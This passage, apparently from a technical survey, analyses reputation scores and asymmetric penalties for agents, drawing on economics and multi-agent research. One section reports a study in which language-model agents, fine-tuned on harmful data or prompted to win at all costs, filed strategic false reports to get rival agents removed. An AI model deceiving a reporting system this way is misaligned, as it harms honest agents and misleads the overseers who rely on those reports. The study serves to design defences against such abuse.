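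The ranking of the systems also depended on how far ahead the seller looked. The older system EigenTrust held out much longer than PeerTrust and TNA-SL against a seller that looked one step ahead, but it did only about as well as TNA-SL against one that looked five steps ahead. A test that uses a fixed pattern of attack, like the one for TrustGuard, can therefore overstate how well a rule resists a strategic agent.

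Building trust and then betraying it is not always the most harmful plan either. *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) studies advisers who rate sellers for a buyer, and measures harm by how little the buyer learns from the ratings. An adviser that is honest at first and then always lies does limited harm to a buyer who can check old ratings, because the buyer can reverse the advice after the first lie. The most harmful advisers mixed truth and lies unpredictably, and were more likely than not to lie even in their first rating. This measure leaves out the money a buyer may lose to a single well-timed lie, so the finding does not contradict the concern about large frauds.

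### False reports among language-model agents

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested symmetric and escalating penalties on agents built from language models. Their agents competed in three simulated environments for 15 rounds:

- In a social media market, each agent advertised a product and earned a reward for every vote its posts received from simulated users.
- In a chatbot market, two agents at a time answered the same request, and the one that users preferred earned the reward.
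- In a fishery, agents harvested from a shared lake whose stock could collapse.

Each environment had rules adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. Agents could report one another for breaking these rules, and agents stopped earning once the system removed them.

Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. Ye and Steinhardt created some of them by fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments, and others by prompting, with instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to openly misusing the reporting system. At first, any report immediately removed its target. The fine-tuned bad agents then filed many false reports in the two markets, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, where overfishing by one agent hurts all the others, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate.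 Ye and Steinhardt take this difference as a sign that the false reports were strategic.

They then gave every agent a score for the reliability of its reports. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to a running total of suspicion against the target. Once the total reaches 2/3, a small language model checks the target's recent actions. If the model confirms the violation, the system removes the target and adds one valid report to the record of each agent that reported it. If the model rejects the claim, the system adds one false report to each of their records instead. An agent that files many false reports gradually loses the ability to trigger a check by itself, but it stays in the environment.

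After v valid and f false reports, the score is

score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty).

A new agent starts at 2/3, just enough for a single report to trigger a check. After f false reports, the penalty is f under the symmetric rule and 3f under a fixed asymmetric rule with a failure weight of 3. Under the escalating rule, the first false report adds 3 to the penalty, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9, so the total is 3f(f + 1)/2.

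The fixed asymmetric rule and the escalating rule give the same score after one false report but different scores after two or more. With six valid reports and three false ones, an agent scores 0.67 under the symmetric rule, 0.44 under the fixed asymmetric rule and 0.30 under the escalating rule.

Ye and Steinhardt analyze the case where a constant share q of an agent's reports is false. The table gives the long-run score, the range of q that keeps it above 2/3, and the largest number of false reports an agent can file without its score ever dropping below 2/3.

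| Rule | Long-run score | Sustainable share of false reports | Out of 300 reports | Out of 3,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 − q | below 1/3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fixed asymmetric, ω = 3 | (1 − q) / (1 + 2q) | below 1/7 | 42 | 428 |
| Escalating | 0 for any q above 0 | none | 9 | 30 |

The last two columns follow from the number of valid reports an agent needs to offset f false ones, which is 2f under the symmetric rule, 6f under the fixed asymmetric rule and 3f(f + 1) under the escalating rule. Under the escalating rule, nine false reports require 270 valid ones, and a tenth raises this to 330. An agent that files ten times as many reports can offset ten times as many false ones under the symmetric rule, but only about three times as many under the escalating rule.

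The fixed asymmetric rule limits laundering but does not end it, just as Salehi-Abari and White found for the four-case rule. The agent can also choose the order of its reports. If it files 200 valid reports first, it can then file 100 false ones in a row under the symmetric rule, 33 under the fixed asymmetric rule and 7 under the escalating rule.

### Results in the simulations

Ye and Steinhardt tested the rules in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with each of four kinds of bad agent. They scored each rule on how well it removed agents that broke the norms while keeping the others. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better. The escalating rule beat the symmetric one in 10 of the 12 settings. In the chatbot market with further-trained bad agents, for example, the escalating rule scored 2.39 and the symmetric rule scored 1.41.

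One of the two exceptions was nearly a tie. The other was the fishery with further-trained bad agents, where the symmetric rule scored 7.65 and the escalating rule 4.47. These agents' reports were mostly accurate, so there was little deliberate abuse to punish, and more of the escalating penalty may have fallen on honest mistakes and on errors by the small checking model.

A harsher system called Backfire, which removes an agent after its first rejected report, did best in five settings. In all five, the bad agents' prompts either hinted at abusing the reporting system or openly ordered it. But with further-trained bad agents in the chatbot market, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than removing agents at random. The escalating rule was best in only four settings, but it came first or second in eleven. Ye and Steinhardt recommend the escalating rule to designers who don't know what kind of adversary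 to expect.

These results are good evidence that the escalating rule works better than the symmetric one. But the main comparison leaves out the fixed asymmetric rule, which keeps the failure weight constant, so the advantage could come from the initial weight of 3, from the escalation, or from both.

Ye and Steinhardt also tried initial weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and never found 1 to be the best choice. Their appendix calls the version with an initial weight of 1 symmetric, but its penalties still grow. The second false report counts as two and the third as three, and the average weight after five false reports is 3, so this test compares a mild escalation with a steep one.

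The evidence for the steeper one is also weak. An initial weight of 3 did better than a weight of 1 in eight of nine settings, but in five of those the difference was less than 0.2, and each result averages only four runs. Chance variation between runs appears larger than that, since in one setting the same rule with a weight of 3 scored 3.13 when Ye and Steinhardt averaged four runs and 3.93 when they averaged eight. To isolate the effect of the failure weight, they would need to run the symmetric, fixed asymmetric and escalating rules side by side from the same starting conditions.

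The scores measure which agents the system removed, so they also don't show whether the penalty changed anyone's behaviour. A rule can score better by giving less weight to reports from unreliable agents, even if those agents keep filing as many false reports as before. In Hazard and Singh's terms, this would be signalling rather than sanctioning.

### Honest errors under an escalating rule

The calculation that rules out laundering under the escalating rule applies equally to an honest agent, because the formula does not take intent into account. The number of valid reports grows in proportion to the total number of reports, while the penalty grows with the square of that total, so any constant error rate eventually drives the score to zero.

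Suppose an honest reporter makes evenly spaced errors in 10% of its reports. Its score falls below 2/3 at the third error, after about 30 reports. The score of a reporter that is wrong 5% of the time falls below 2/3 at the sixth error, after about 120 reports, and that of a reporter that is wrong 1% of the time falls below 2/3 after roughly 3,300 reports. Under the fixed asymmetric rule, all three would stay above 2/3 in the long run, with scores of 0.75, 0.86 and 0.97.

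Ye and Steinhardt's simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few to show the full extent of this decline. A coordinator that sends an agent thousands of tasks would see all of it. The growing penalty that Salehi-Abari and White proposed has a similar flaw, because honest failures also increase it and nothing reduces it.

A forgetting factor would keep the score from falling to zero. If old false reports fade, the count f settles at a level that depends on the error rate, and the penalty stops growing. But the agent could then sustain some rate of false reports again, because the rule prevents laundering only if every failure counts permanently.

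## When a heavier penalty deters, and what it costs

A strategic agent will stay honest if it would gain less from cheating than it would lose in work, so a reputation system can deter cheating without making it impossible. A coordinator can calculate how large that loss must be.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent in good standing earns 1 per period, and a single cheat brings it an extra gain g at once. The coordinator notices the cheat and gives the agent no paid work for the next T periods, after which the agent returns to good standing. The agent values income one period from now at a fraction δ of the same income today. This discount factor can reflect impatience or the chance that the work will end. The agent stays honest if

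g ≤ δ + δ² + … + δ^T = δ(1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ).

Suppose an agent gains 3 by cheating and has a discount factor of 0.95. If it is then excluded, it loses 0.95 in the first period, 0.90 in the second and 0.86 in the third. These losses total 2.71, so the agent still gains by cheating. A fourth period raises the total to 3.52, which is enough to deter it. Four periods also deter an agent that plans to cheat again after each return, because it loses more than it gains in every round of cheating and exclusion.

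Heavier penalties can deter cheating only up to a limit. An agent with a discount factor δ of 0.95 loses δ/(1 − δ), or 19, even if it is permanently excluded, so no penalty will deter it from a cheat worth 25. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 loses only 2.33 from permanent exclusion, so it will cheat for a gain of 3.

### How the failure weight sets the recovery time

The failure weight affects this condition only through T, the time an agent needs to recover. Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, pair the update rule with a payoff function, which gives the agent's expected earnings at each score. T depends on both the update rule and the payoff function.

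Suppose the coordinator gives paid work to agents that score at least 0.8, and one unpaid trial task per period to the rest. It updates scores with a two-speed moving average in which a success closes a tenth of the gap to 1. If a failure removes a tenth of the score, an agent close to 1 drops to 0.9 and loses no work. If a failure removes three tenths, the agent drops to 0.7 and needs four successes to get back above 0.8. A failure weight of 3 is therefore just enough to deter a gain of 3. With a weight of 6, the agent drops to 0.4 and loses eleven periods of paid work.

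The coordinator could get the same four periods from the symmetric rule by raising the threshold to 0.93. A heavier weight and a higher threshold have the same effect after an isolated failure by an agent with a score near 1.

Weighted counts without forgetting protect agents with long good records, so the failure weight needed to deter them grows with the record. At a threshold of 0.8, an agent with 20 successes and no failures loses four periods only if the failure weight exceeds 5. For an agent with 100 successes, the weight must exceed 25.

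### When honest agents also fail

So far, tasks have failed only when an agent cheated. Now suppose that honest agents fail on 5% of tasks, and that the coordinator cannot tell these failures from cheating. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the coordinator pays in advance and that trial tasks always succeed.

Deterrence becomes weaker for two reasons. The agent already runs a 5% risk of failure when it is honest, so cheating adds only 95 percentage points. Good standing is also worth less, because an honest agent will sometimes lose it by accident. If α is the honest failure rate, the discounted income of an honest agent in good standing is

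V = 1 / (1 − δ + αδ(1 − δ^T)),

and the agent stays honest if

g ≤ (1 − α) × δ(1 − δ^T) × V.

With four lost periods, the right-hand side is 2.85, slightly less than the gain of 3. With five it is 3.36, so the coordinator now needs five lost periods. The table gives the results for other lengths, with δ = 0.95.

| Periods lost per failure | Largest gain deterred, no honest failures | Largest gain deterred, 5% honest failures | Honest agent's discounted income (20 without penalties) | Share of periods in good standing |
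|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.27 | 17.61 | 87% |
| 4 | 3.52 | 2.85 | 17.00 | 83% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 3.36 | 16.46 | 80% |
| 10 | 7.62 | 5.24 | 14.48 | 67% |
| 20 | 12.19 | 7.19 | 12.43 | 50% |
| All later periods | 19.00 | 9.26 | 10.26 | 0% in the long run |

If cheating never gains an agent more than 3, a penalty of five lost periods already deters it, and raising the penalty to ten only lowers an honest agent's income by another 12%. If a few tasks offer a gain of 5, the coordinator needs the ten-period penalty, and honest agents then lose ten periods after every failure, even on tasks where cheating would have gained them nothing.

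As honest agents fail more often, deterrence requires longer exclusions, and honest agents spend less time in good standing. At a 10% failure rate, deterring a gain of 3 takes six periods of exclusion, and honest agents spend 62.5% of their time in good standing. At 20%, it takes 31 periods, and the share falls to 14%. Above about 21%, even permanent exclusion fails to deter, because honest agents lose their standing so often that it is no longer worth protecting. Deterrence through the score therefore works best on tasks that honest agents seldom fail.

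The moving average is harsher than the table shows when failures come close together. An agent that has just returned to paid work has a score of 0.803. A second failure lowers it to 0.562, and the agent then needs eight successes to return to paid work, instead of the four it needed after the first failure.

### Punishing bad luck

Cartels face the same problem. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit output to keep the market price high, but cannot see how much the others produce. Each firm sees only the price, which falls when another firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods before colluding again. A firm that overproduces earns more at once but makes a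 return to competition, when profits are lower, more likely. In equilibrium these two effects balance, and no firm gains by breaking the agreement.

Since no firm cheats, weak demand causes every punishment, and every firm knows it. The firms must still carry out the punishment, because if they excused a low price whenever everyone had behaved well, overproducing would carry no risk and would be profitable again. A coordinator whose penalty deters cheating is in the same position. All its agents are honest and every failure is bad luck, so a drop in an agent's score is no reason to expect worse work from it. The coordinator must still withhold work from that agent, which conflicts with using the score to find the best agent for each task.

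Green and Porter give an example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each punishment lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore collude in 1/(1 + 10 × 0.025), or 80%, of weeks. These values are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. The agent above, with a failure rate of 5% and five lost periods, also spends 80% of its time in good standing. The railroads had to punish everyone at once, whereas a coordinator can withhold work from a single agent.

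Green and Porter also point out that under the most profitable agreement, firms accept less than the full monopoly profit in normal periods. This reduces the temptation to cheat, so punishments can be rarer and shorter. A coordinator can similarly reduce the temptation by splitting a large task into parts that it checks separately. If that lowers the gain from cheating from 3 to 2, three lost periods are enough to deter it, and an honest agent's income rises from 16.46 to 17.61.

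### The smallest cost to honest sellers

*Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) works out how little such a deterrent can cost on a site like eBay. In its model, one seller auctions an item to new buyers in every period. The winner pays, and the seller then decides whether to spend c on delivering what was promised. The item turns out bad with probability α if the seller spends c and with a higher probability β if not. The buyer leaves a positive or negative rating, and the site publishes roughly how many of the last N ratings were negative.

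Effort lowers the chance of a negative rating by β − α, and the loss from a bad rating starts one period later. A seller will therefore make the effort only if each negative rating reduces the value of its future income by at least

c / (δ(β − α)).

With c = 3, α = 0.05, β = 1 and δ = 0.95, this is 3.32. In the best equilibrium, a negative rating costs the seller exactly this much. Honest failures then cost the seller an average of αc/(β − α) per period, or 0.16 out of an income of 1. If the penalty is instead exclusion for five periods, the average cost rises to 0.18, because four periods are too few and five are slightly more than necessary.

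Dellarocas proved that no published history of ratings can raise the seller's maximum income. The maximum is the same whether a site shows only the latest rating, the last thirty, or the full record. Buyers in the model already know the seller's costs and abilities, so they learn nothing from old ratings, and a rating only triggers a penalty of the right size. The site in the model also counts each rating once, and the penalty comes from buyers, who bid less when they see a negative rating. A score that weights failures more heavily uses the same ratings, so it cannot raise the maximum in this setting either.

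After a negative rating, buyers bid less because they correctly expect less effort from the seller. Suppose the site shows one rating, effort costs 3, and honest work leaves a profit of 1. After a negative rating, the seller makes an effort only 17% of the time, and the winning price falls from 4.00 to 0.68. The seller has a reason to avoid bad ratings because it slacks after getting one, even through bad luck, and buyers lower their bids in response.

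Mistaken ratings increase honest sellers' losses. If honest sales go wrong 1% of the time and dishonest ones 99% of the time, honest sellers lose about 0.010c per period. If buyers also give the wrong rating after 5% of sales, the loss rises to 0.067c, more than six times as much. A coordinator whose checks are often wrong may therefore gain more from better checks than from a different penalty.

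Missing ratings are a reason to weight failures more heavily, for deterrence as well as for accuracy. If buyers report only half of the bad sales, each reported one has to cost the seller twice as much. Dellarocas finds that the site should count silence as a positive rating. The seller's best possible income then stays the same, because penalties are larger but rarer, although the seller needs a higher profit margin for honesty to pay.

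These results rest on strong assumptions:

- Buyers know the seller's costs and its chances of success with and without effort.
- The seller stays in the market indefinitely under one name, and each buyer deals with it once.
- There are only two levels of effort and two outcomes, and a bad item is worthless.
- Everyone acts rationally and settles on the best available equilibrium.
- Buyers value a good item highly enough compared with the cost of effort.

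The last requirement becomes stricter as the record gets longer. In the example with a profit of 1, the proof covers only records of up to five ratings, although the difference is slight for sellers who trade often. The journal version, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, finds that the results also hold approximately when several sellers compete for many buyers.

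Dellarocas considers the first assumption reasonable for online retail, where the seller's main choice is whether to ship the item. It is less reasonable for professional services, where skill varies and clients do not know it. A longer record there helps clients learn how able each seller is.

Dellarocas also compares the model with ratings on eBay. If honest sales go wrong 1% of the time and half of all sales receive no rating, the model predicts that 0.98% of ratings will be negative, close to the actual share. This is weak support, because the prediction depends mostly on the assumed 1%.

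### Agents that change their names

An agent can escape a penalty by starting again under a new name, so it never loses more than it would by restarting. Under the beta rule, a newcomer starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.8 after three successes. If new names are free, an agent that cheats loses at most three periods, worth 2.71, so an agent that gains 3 by cheating still benefits overall, whatever the failure weight. Under the moving average in the earlier example, a newcomer that starts at 0.5 needs nine successes to reach 0.8, so penalties of up to nine periods keep their full effect and longer ones add no deterrence.

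Heavier penalties also give agents more reason to abandon a damaged name. Prost concludes that making reputation easier to lose than to gain works only if agents lose something by taking a new identity, for instance because newcomers start with a low score. In an open network where an identity is just a cryptographic key, an agent can create as many identities as it likes.

In Dellarocas's model, if sellers can change names for free and newcomers start with a clean record, sellers always cheat and buyers expect them to. A seller has no reason to avoid a negative rating because it can drop its name after the first one. Starting every newcomer with the worst possible record solves this, but honest newcomers then lose earnings because of other sellers' misconduct. In the example, a newcomer who could otherwise expect to earn 16.84 would lose 3.32 on a site that shows one rating. This loss grows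 in proportion to the number of ratings shown, so when name changes are free, a one-rating record is strictly better than a longer one.

### Agents that are about to leave

An agent with only three tasks left can lose at most 2.71, so it will take a gain of 3 whatever the coordinator does to its score. Vu and Aberer (2008), in *Effective Usage of Computational Trust Models in Rational Environments*, calculate how long before leaving a seller starts to cheat. In their model, buyers use an algorithm to check whether the latest rating of a seller is true, and permanently blacklist the seller once k checks have found it cheating. If the algorithm errs with a probability of at most ε, a rational seller cooperates in all but its last Δ sales, where Δ is

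v / (u((1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

rounded down, and at least 1. Here v is the largest gain from a cheat and u is the smallest income from an honest sale. Future income is not discounted. With v = 3, u = 1, ε = 0.05 and k = 1, the seller may cheat in its last three sales. If a cheat is worth 30, it may do so in its last 33. Vu and Aberer suggest that a central marketplace could cover this period by holding a deposit of Δ times v until the seller leaves with a clean record.

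They conclude that any algorithm with an error rate below 50% is good enough for sellers who stay a very long time, and that preventing name changes matters more than accuracy. The second conclusion agrees with Dellarocas, but the first is too strong. In their proof, they count the seller's full income from later sales and ignore the chance that the algorithm will blacklist an honest seller in the meantime. This hardly matters at an error rate of 5%, because an honest seller can still expect about 20 more sales. At 30%, an honest seller can expect only 3.3 sales at 1 each, while a seller that cheats every time can expect 1.4 sales at 4 each, for a total income of 5.7 instead of 3.3.

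The marketplace can fix this by blacklisting a seller only when two checks agree. If the checks make independent errors, an honest seller's risk of being blacklisted falls from 30% to 9% per sale, and its expected income rises to 11.1, while constant cheating earns 8.2. In this case, the more lenient rule deters better than the harsh one because it makes honest work worth more.

### Agents that stop trying

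A penalty can also weaken an agent's incentive to avoid further failures. Under the moving average with a failure weight of 3 and a threshold of 0.8, a failure costs an agent near 1 four periods of income, starting immediately. An agent at 0.2 needs thirteen more successes to reach the threshold if it succeeds now, and fourteen if it fails. Failing again therefore costs it one period of income, fourteen periods from now. That loss is equivalent to only 0.49 of a period's income today, so the agent has little reason to take care.

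Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found a pattern on eBay that fits this concern. After a seller's first negative rating, sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage to sales. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

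An earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's paper includes a theoretical model in which a seller's effort falls after its first negative rating, which would explain why the next ones come sooner. However, the evidence on effort is indirect. Buyers may complain more readily once someone else has, or a problem with a supplier may cause several bad sales in a row. Similarly, the bad ratings before a seller leaves could come from a seller who cheats because it plans to leave or from a failing business that closes.

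If effort does fall after a loss, a heavier failure weight gives high-scoring agents more reason to protect their scores, but it also pushes failing agents further into the range where they have little to lose. A coordinator can limit this second effect by keeping recovery short enough that each success brings an agent noticeably closer to paid work.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

The deterrence condition assumes an agent that knows the rule and works out the consequences before it acts. A learning agent may do neither. It tries actions and repeats those that earned rewards, so a penalty influences it only after it has cheated and experienced the loss.

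In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated 40,000 such agents on a grid. Each agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its four neighbours or defect, and defecting against a cooperator gave a higher payoff than cooperating. Reputation ran from 0 to 100. Under the symmetric rule, cooperation added one point and defection removed one. Under an asymmetric rule with a setting of 3, defection removed three points from agents at 50 or above, and cooperation added three points to agents below 50. All other changes remained one point.

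Asymmetric updating increased cooperation. In the version where agents with low reputations also experimented more, most of the benefit came as the setting rose just above 1, and further increases added less and less. By a setting of 2, most agents with high reputations were cooperators and most with low reputations were defectors.

Random experimentation disrupted cooperation most at intermediate rates, and stronger asymmetry reduced the damage. As with honest failures, agents did not choose these random defections for gain, but here the heavier penalty helped the group withstand them.

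The rule is harsh towards agents with good reputations and generous towards those with bad ones. The simulations strengthened both parts together, so the result does not show that a uniform failure weight would have the same effect. The generous part may matter as much as the harsh one, since it lets an agent recover a lost reputation quickly.

The agents also had an unusually direct reason to care about reputation, because it made up 60% of the weight in each agent's reward in the main simulations. An agent working for a coordinator, by contrast, benefits from its score only through later work. When Li and colleagues removed reputation from the reward, combining asymmetric updating with reputation-based experimentation still produced more cooperation than either alone. In that test, however, reputation affected behaviour only by changing how often agents experimented.

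Agents find it harder to learn from a delayed penalty. In the main simulations, a loss of reputation immediately lowered the reward for the same action, whereas a coordinator's penalty takes away income over several later periods. The simulated agents had a discount factor of 0.8. Under the deterrence condition, an agent that discounts this heavily would need to lose seven periods of income, instead of four, before the loss outweighed a gain of 3. If training ends before those periods arrive, the agent learns only that cheating gained it 3.

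## What a heavier failure weight does when behaviour is fixed

The penalties in the last section helped only when agents changed their behaviour. For a fixed-policy agent, a heavier failure weight changes only the score the coordinator reads.

### The long-run score

Suppose the coordinator uses weighted counts for an agent with success rate p. Each task adds p to the success count on average, and ω(1 − p) to the failure count. After many tasks the two imagined outcomes hardly matter, and the score approaches

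long-run score = p / (p + ω(1 − p)).

If a model succeeds with probability p = 0.9 and each failure has weight ω = 3, ten tasks add an average of 9 to the success count and 3 to the failure count, so the score approaches 9/12, or 0.75.

The formula is simpler in odds. The score divided by one minus the score is p / (ω(1 − p)), which is the agent's true odds divided by ω. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds of the score = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln ω.

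A failure weight of 3 subtracts ln 3, about 1.10, from the log-odds of every agent, good or bad. The same shift lowers some agents' probabilities more than others'.

| Success rate | True log-odds | Log-odds of the score, ω = 3 | Long-run score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
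| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.50 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The shortfall peaks at 0.27, for an agent that succeeds 63% of the time. It is close to zero for agents that almost never fail, so a designer who tests the rule only on excellent agents may not notice it.

Forgetting doesn't remove the error either. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* derives the same formula for counts that fade. With a forgetting factor γ, each count settles at 1/(1 − γ) times the amount one task adds to it, and this multiplier cancels when the coordinator divides one count by the total. In a simulation with γ = 0.985 and ω = 3, scores settled within 0.007 of the formula on average. The simulated outcomes came from fixed probabilities, so this confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether a heavier weight improves behaviour.

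A two-speed moving average, which moves the score toward 1 at rate u after a success and toward 0 at rate d after a failure, has the same long-run average, with d/u in place of ω. The score stops drifting when the average gain, p × u × (1 − score), equals the average loss, (1 − p) × d × score. With u = 0.10 and d = 0.30, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time (p = 0.9) again averages 0.75.

Ye and Steinhardt's long-run score for their fixed asymmetric rule is the same formula, with the share of false reports as the failure rate. They caution that it assumes a constant share, and that a real adversary may adapt. A fixed-policy agent with a steady mix of tasks meets this assumption exactly, so their formulas describe it better than they describe the attackers they had in mind.

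*Trust-Gated Capability Control* presents the low score as an advantage, because a collapse in reliability is "amplified into a sharp trust drop". In its example, an agent's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.3. With ω = 3, the long-run score falls from 0.75 to about 0.13, a drop of 0.62, while a symmetric score would drop by 0.60. The two drops are equal in log-odds, because the rule subtracts ln 3 both before and after the success rate falls. The heavier weight mostly moves the score closer to the cut-off while the agent is still performing well.

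Anyone who knows ω can undo the shift in a settled score by multiplying its odds by ω. For example, if ω = 3, a score of 0.75 has odds of 3, and 3 × 3 = 9, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.9. But someone who receives only the score can't tell whether the agent succeeds 75% of the time and was scored with a symmetric rule, or succeeds 90% of the time and was scored with ω = 3.

### Points push agents to the ends of the scale

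Points rules distort the score differently, by exaggerating small differences between agents. If a success adds 1 point and a failure subtracts 3, an agent that succeeds with probability p gains 4p − 3 points per task on average, which is zero at p = 0.75. An agent at 0.76 gains an average of 0.04 points per task and an agent at 0.74 loses 0.04, so given a long enough record and a wide enough scale, their scores end up at opposite ends.

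The rule can also be too generous. If scores run from 0 to 1, and each success adds 0.05 while each failure subtracts 0.15, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a score of 1 two thirds of the time and averages 0.95. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time averages about 0.11. The score can show whether an agent's success rate is above or below 75%, but it is a poor guide to how far above or below.

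### What happens to rankings

Weighted counts keep agents in the right order when their records are equally long and cover the same tasks. Of two agents with 100 tasks each, the one with more successes has the higher score for any ω. A coordinator that only has to pick the best of several such agents can therefore weight failures more heavily without changing its choice.

A heavier failure weight can change the ranking of agents whose records differ in length. Under the symmetric rule, an agent with 90 successes in 100 tasks scores 0.892 and a newcomer with two successes in two tasks scores 0.75. With ω = 3, the experienced agent's score falls to 0.746, while the newcomer, which has no failures, stays at 0.75. Under the same weight, the score of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time settles at 0.44, below the 0.5 that the coordinator gives to an agent it knows nothing about.

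Averaging scores across kinds of task can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent succeeds on 99% of short scripts and 50% of database migrations, and another succeeds on 76% of both. The second agent has the higher average success rate, at 76% against 74.5%. With ω = 3, however, the first agent ranks higher, because it scores 0.97 and 0.25, an average of 0.61, while the second scores 0.51 on both.

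Unequal weights spread the scores of good agents further apart. Success rates of 0.8 and 0.9 become scores of 0.57 and 0.75, which widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.18. *Three heads are better than two*, a study of learning in groups, cites a proof by Cazé and van der Meer that a learner with unequal step sizes can separate the values of its options better in the long run than a learner with equal ones. This helps a learner whose choices depend on the size of the gap. When the scores are weighted counts over equally long records, unequal weights increase the chance variation along with the gap, and the coordinator is no more likely to rank the better agent first.

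Comparisons with anything outside the system also fail. If a human contractor succeeds on 85% of tasks and the coordinator reads the agent's score of 0.75 as a probability, it will hire the contractor, even though the agent succeeds on 90%.

### A failure weight as a raised threshold

If a failed task loses L times as much as a successful one gains, delegating is worthwhile when the agent's odds of success exceed L. If a coordinator calculates these odds from a score that counts each failure ω times, it admits an agent only when the agent's true odds exceed ωL. The failure weight therefore has the same effect as multiplying the assumed loss by ω, whatever the cut-off.

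| Cut-off on the score | Loss that justifies this cut-off | Success rate needed when ω = 3 | Loss that justifies this success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.750 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.875 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.964 | 27 |

With ω = 3 and a cut-off of 0.7, the coordinator admits only agents that succeed more than 87.5% of the time. It would admit the same agents with a symmetric score and a cut-off of 0.875. That cut-off is right for a task where a failure loses seven times as much as a success gains.

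A designer who has already chosen the cut-off to suit the loss from a failure will count that loss twice by also giving failures a heavier weight. In the example of the change to a live database, a failure loses 9 and the right cut-off is 0.9. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would bring the coordinator an average of 0.5 per task (0.95 − 0.05 × 9). With ω = 3, its score is only 0.86, so the coordinator turns it away.

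Some published cut-offs are stricter than they look for the same reason. In its simulation, *Trust-Gated Capability Control* revokes a high-risk permission when a combined score from five kinds of check drops below 0.55. With ω = 3, even an honest agent would eventually lose the permission if it passed each kind of check less than about 79% of the time. Li and colleagues made DynaTrust's score gradual partly to allow for occasional hallucinations (confident false statements made without ill intent), but how many it allows for depends on the failure weight. On equally important tasks and with a cut-off of 0.3, a weight of 10 would eventually exclude a harmless agent that the system flags on more than 19% of its instructions, and a weight of 50 would exclude one flagged on more than 4.5%.

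The same equivalence holds in machine learning for classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as fraudulent and legitimate payments. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves by what factor to multiply the weight of the negative training examples so that an existing probability cut-off has the same effect as a desired one. The factor is the odds at the desired cut-off divided by the odds at the existing one. To make a cut-off of 0.7 act like one of 0.875, the factor is 7 divided by 7/3, which is again 3.

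Elkan nevertheless advises against reweighting, and recommends estimating probabilities from the unweighted data and applying the costs when making the decision. One of Elkan's reasons is that reweighting has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers. That reason doesn't apply to reputation scores, because a failure weight has its full effect on a score.

A better reason for the coordinator is that the loss from a mistake varies from task to task, as in Elkan's example of credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60% likely to be legitimate, a $100 payment at 85% and a $1,000 payment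 at 96%. The bank can apply all three thresholds to the same probability estimate if that estimate leaves out the losses. If it built the loss from a $1,000 fraud into the estimate, it would refuse many $10 payments that it should approve.

### Weighted votes

A coordinator may also ask several agents the same question and combine their answers, giving more weight to the more reliable agents. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) shows that the best rule for yes-or-no questions weights each vote by the agent's log-odds of being correct, ln(p/(1 − p)).

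The rule works because independent evidence adds up in log-odds. If yes and no are equally likely at the start and the agents err independently, each vote adds that agent's log-odds of being right to the total for its answer. The answer with the larger total is more likely to be right. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves this by pairing each pattern of right and wrong agents with its mirror image.

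Take one agent that is right 80% of the time and six that are right 70% of the time. Their weights are 1.39 and 0.85. If the stronger agent is right, the vote succeeds when at least three of the other six are right too, which has a probability of 0.930. If the stronger agent is wrong, at least four of the six must be right, which has a probability of 0.744. The accuracy of the vote is

0.8 × 0.930 + 0.2 × 0.744 = 0.892.

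With ω = 3, the long-run scores are 0.57 for the stronger agent and 0.44 for the six weaker ones, and their weights become 0.29 and −0.25. The coordinator counts an answer from an agent with a negative weight as evidence for the opposite answer. If the coordinator sets negative weights to zero, the stronger agent decides alone, and accuracy falls from 89% to 80%. If it keeps the negative weights, it is right only 22% of the time, because it usually does the opposite of what six fairly good agents advise.

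A heavier failure weight can make the vote less accurate even when every agent's voting weight stays positive. Suppose one agent is right 95% of the time and six are right 80% of the time. The correct weights give the best agent 2.1 times the voting weight of each other agent, and the vote is right 98.1% of the time. With ω = 3, the ratio rises to 6.4, so the best agent outvotes the other six together and the vote's accuracy falls to 95%.

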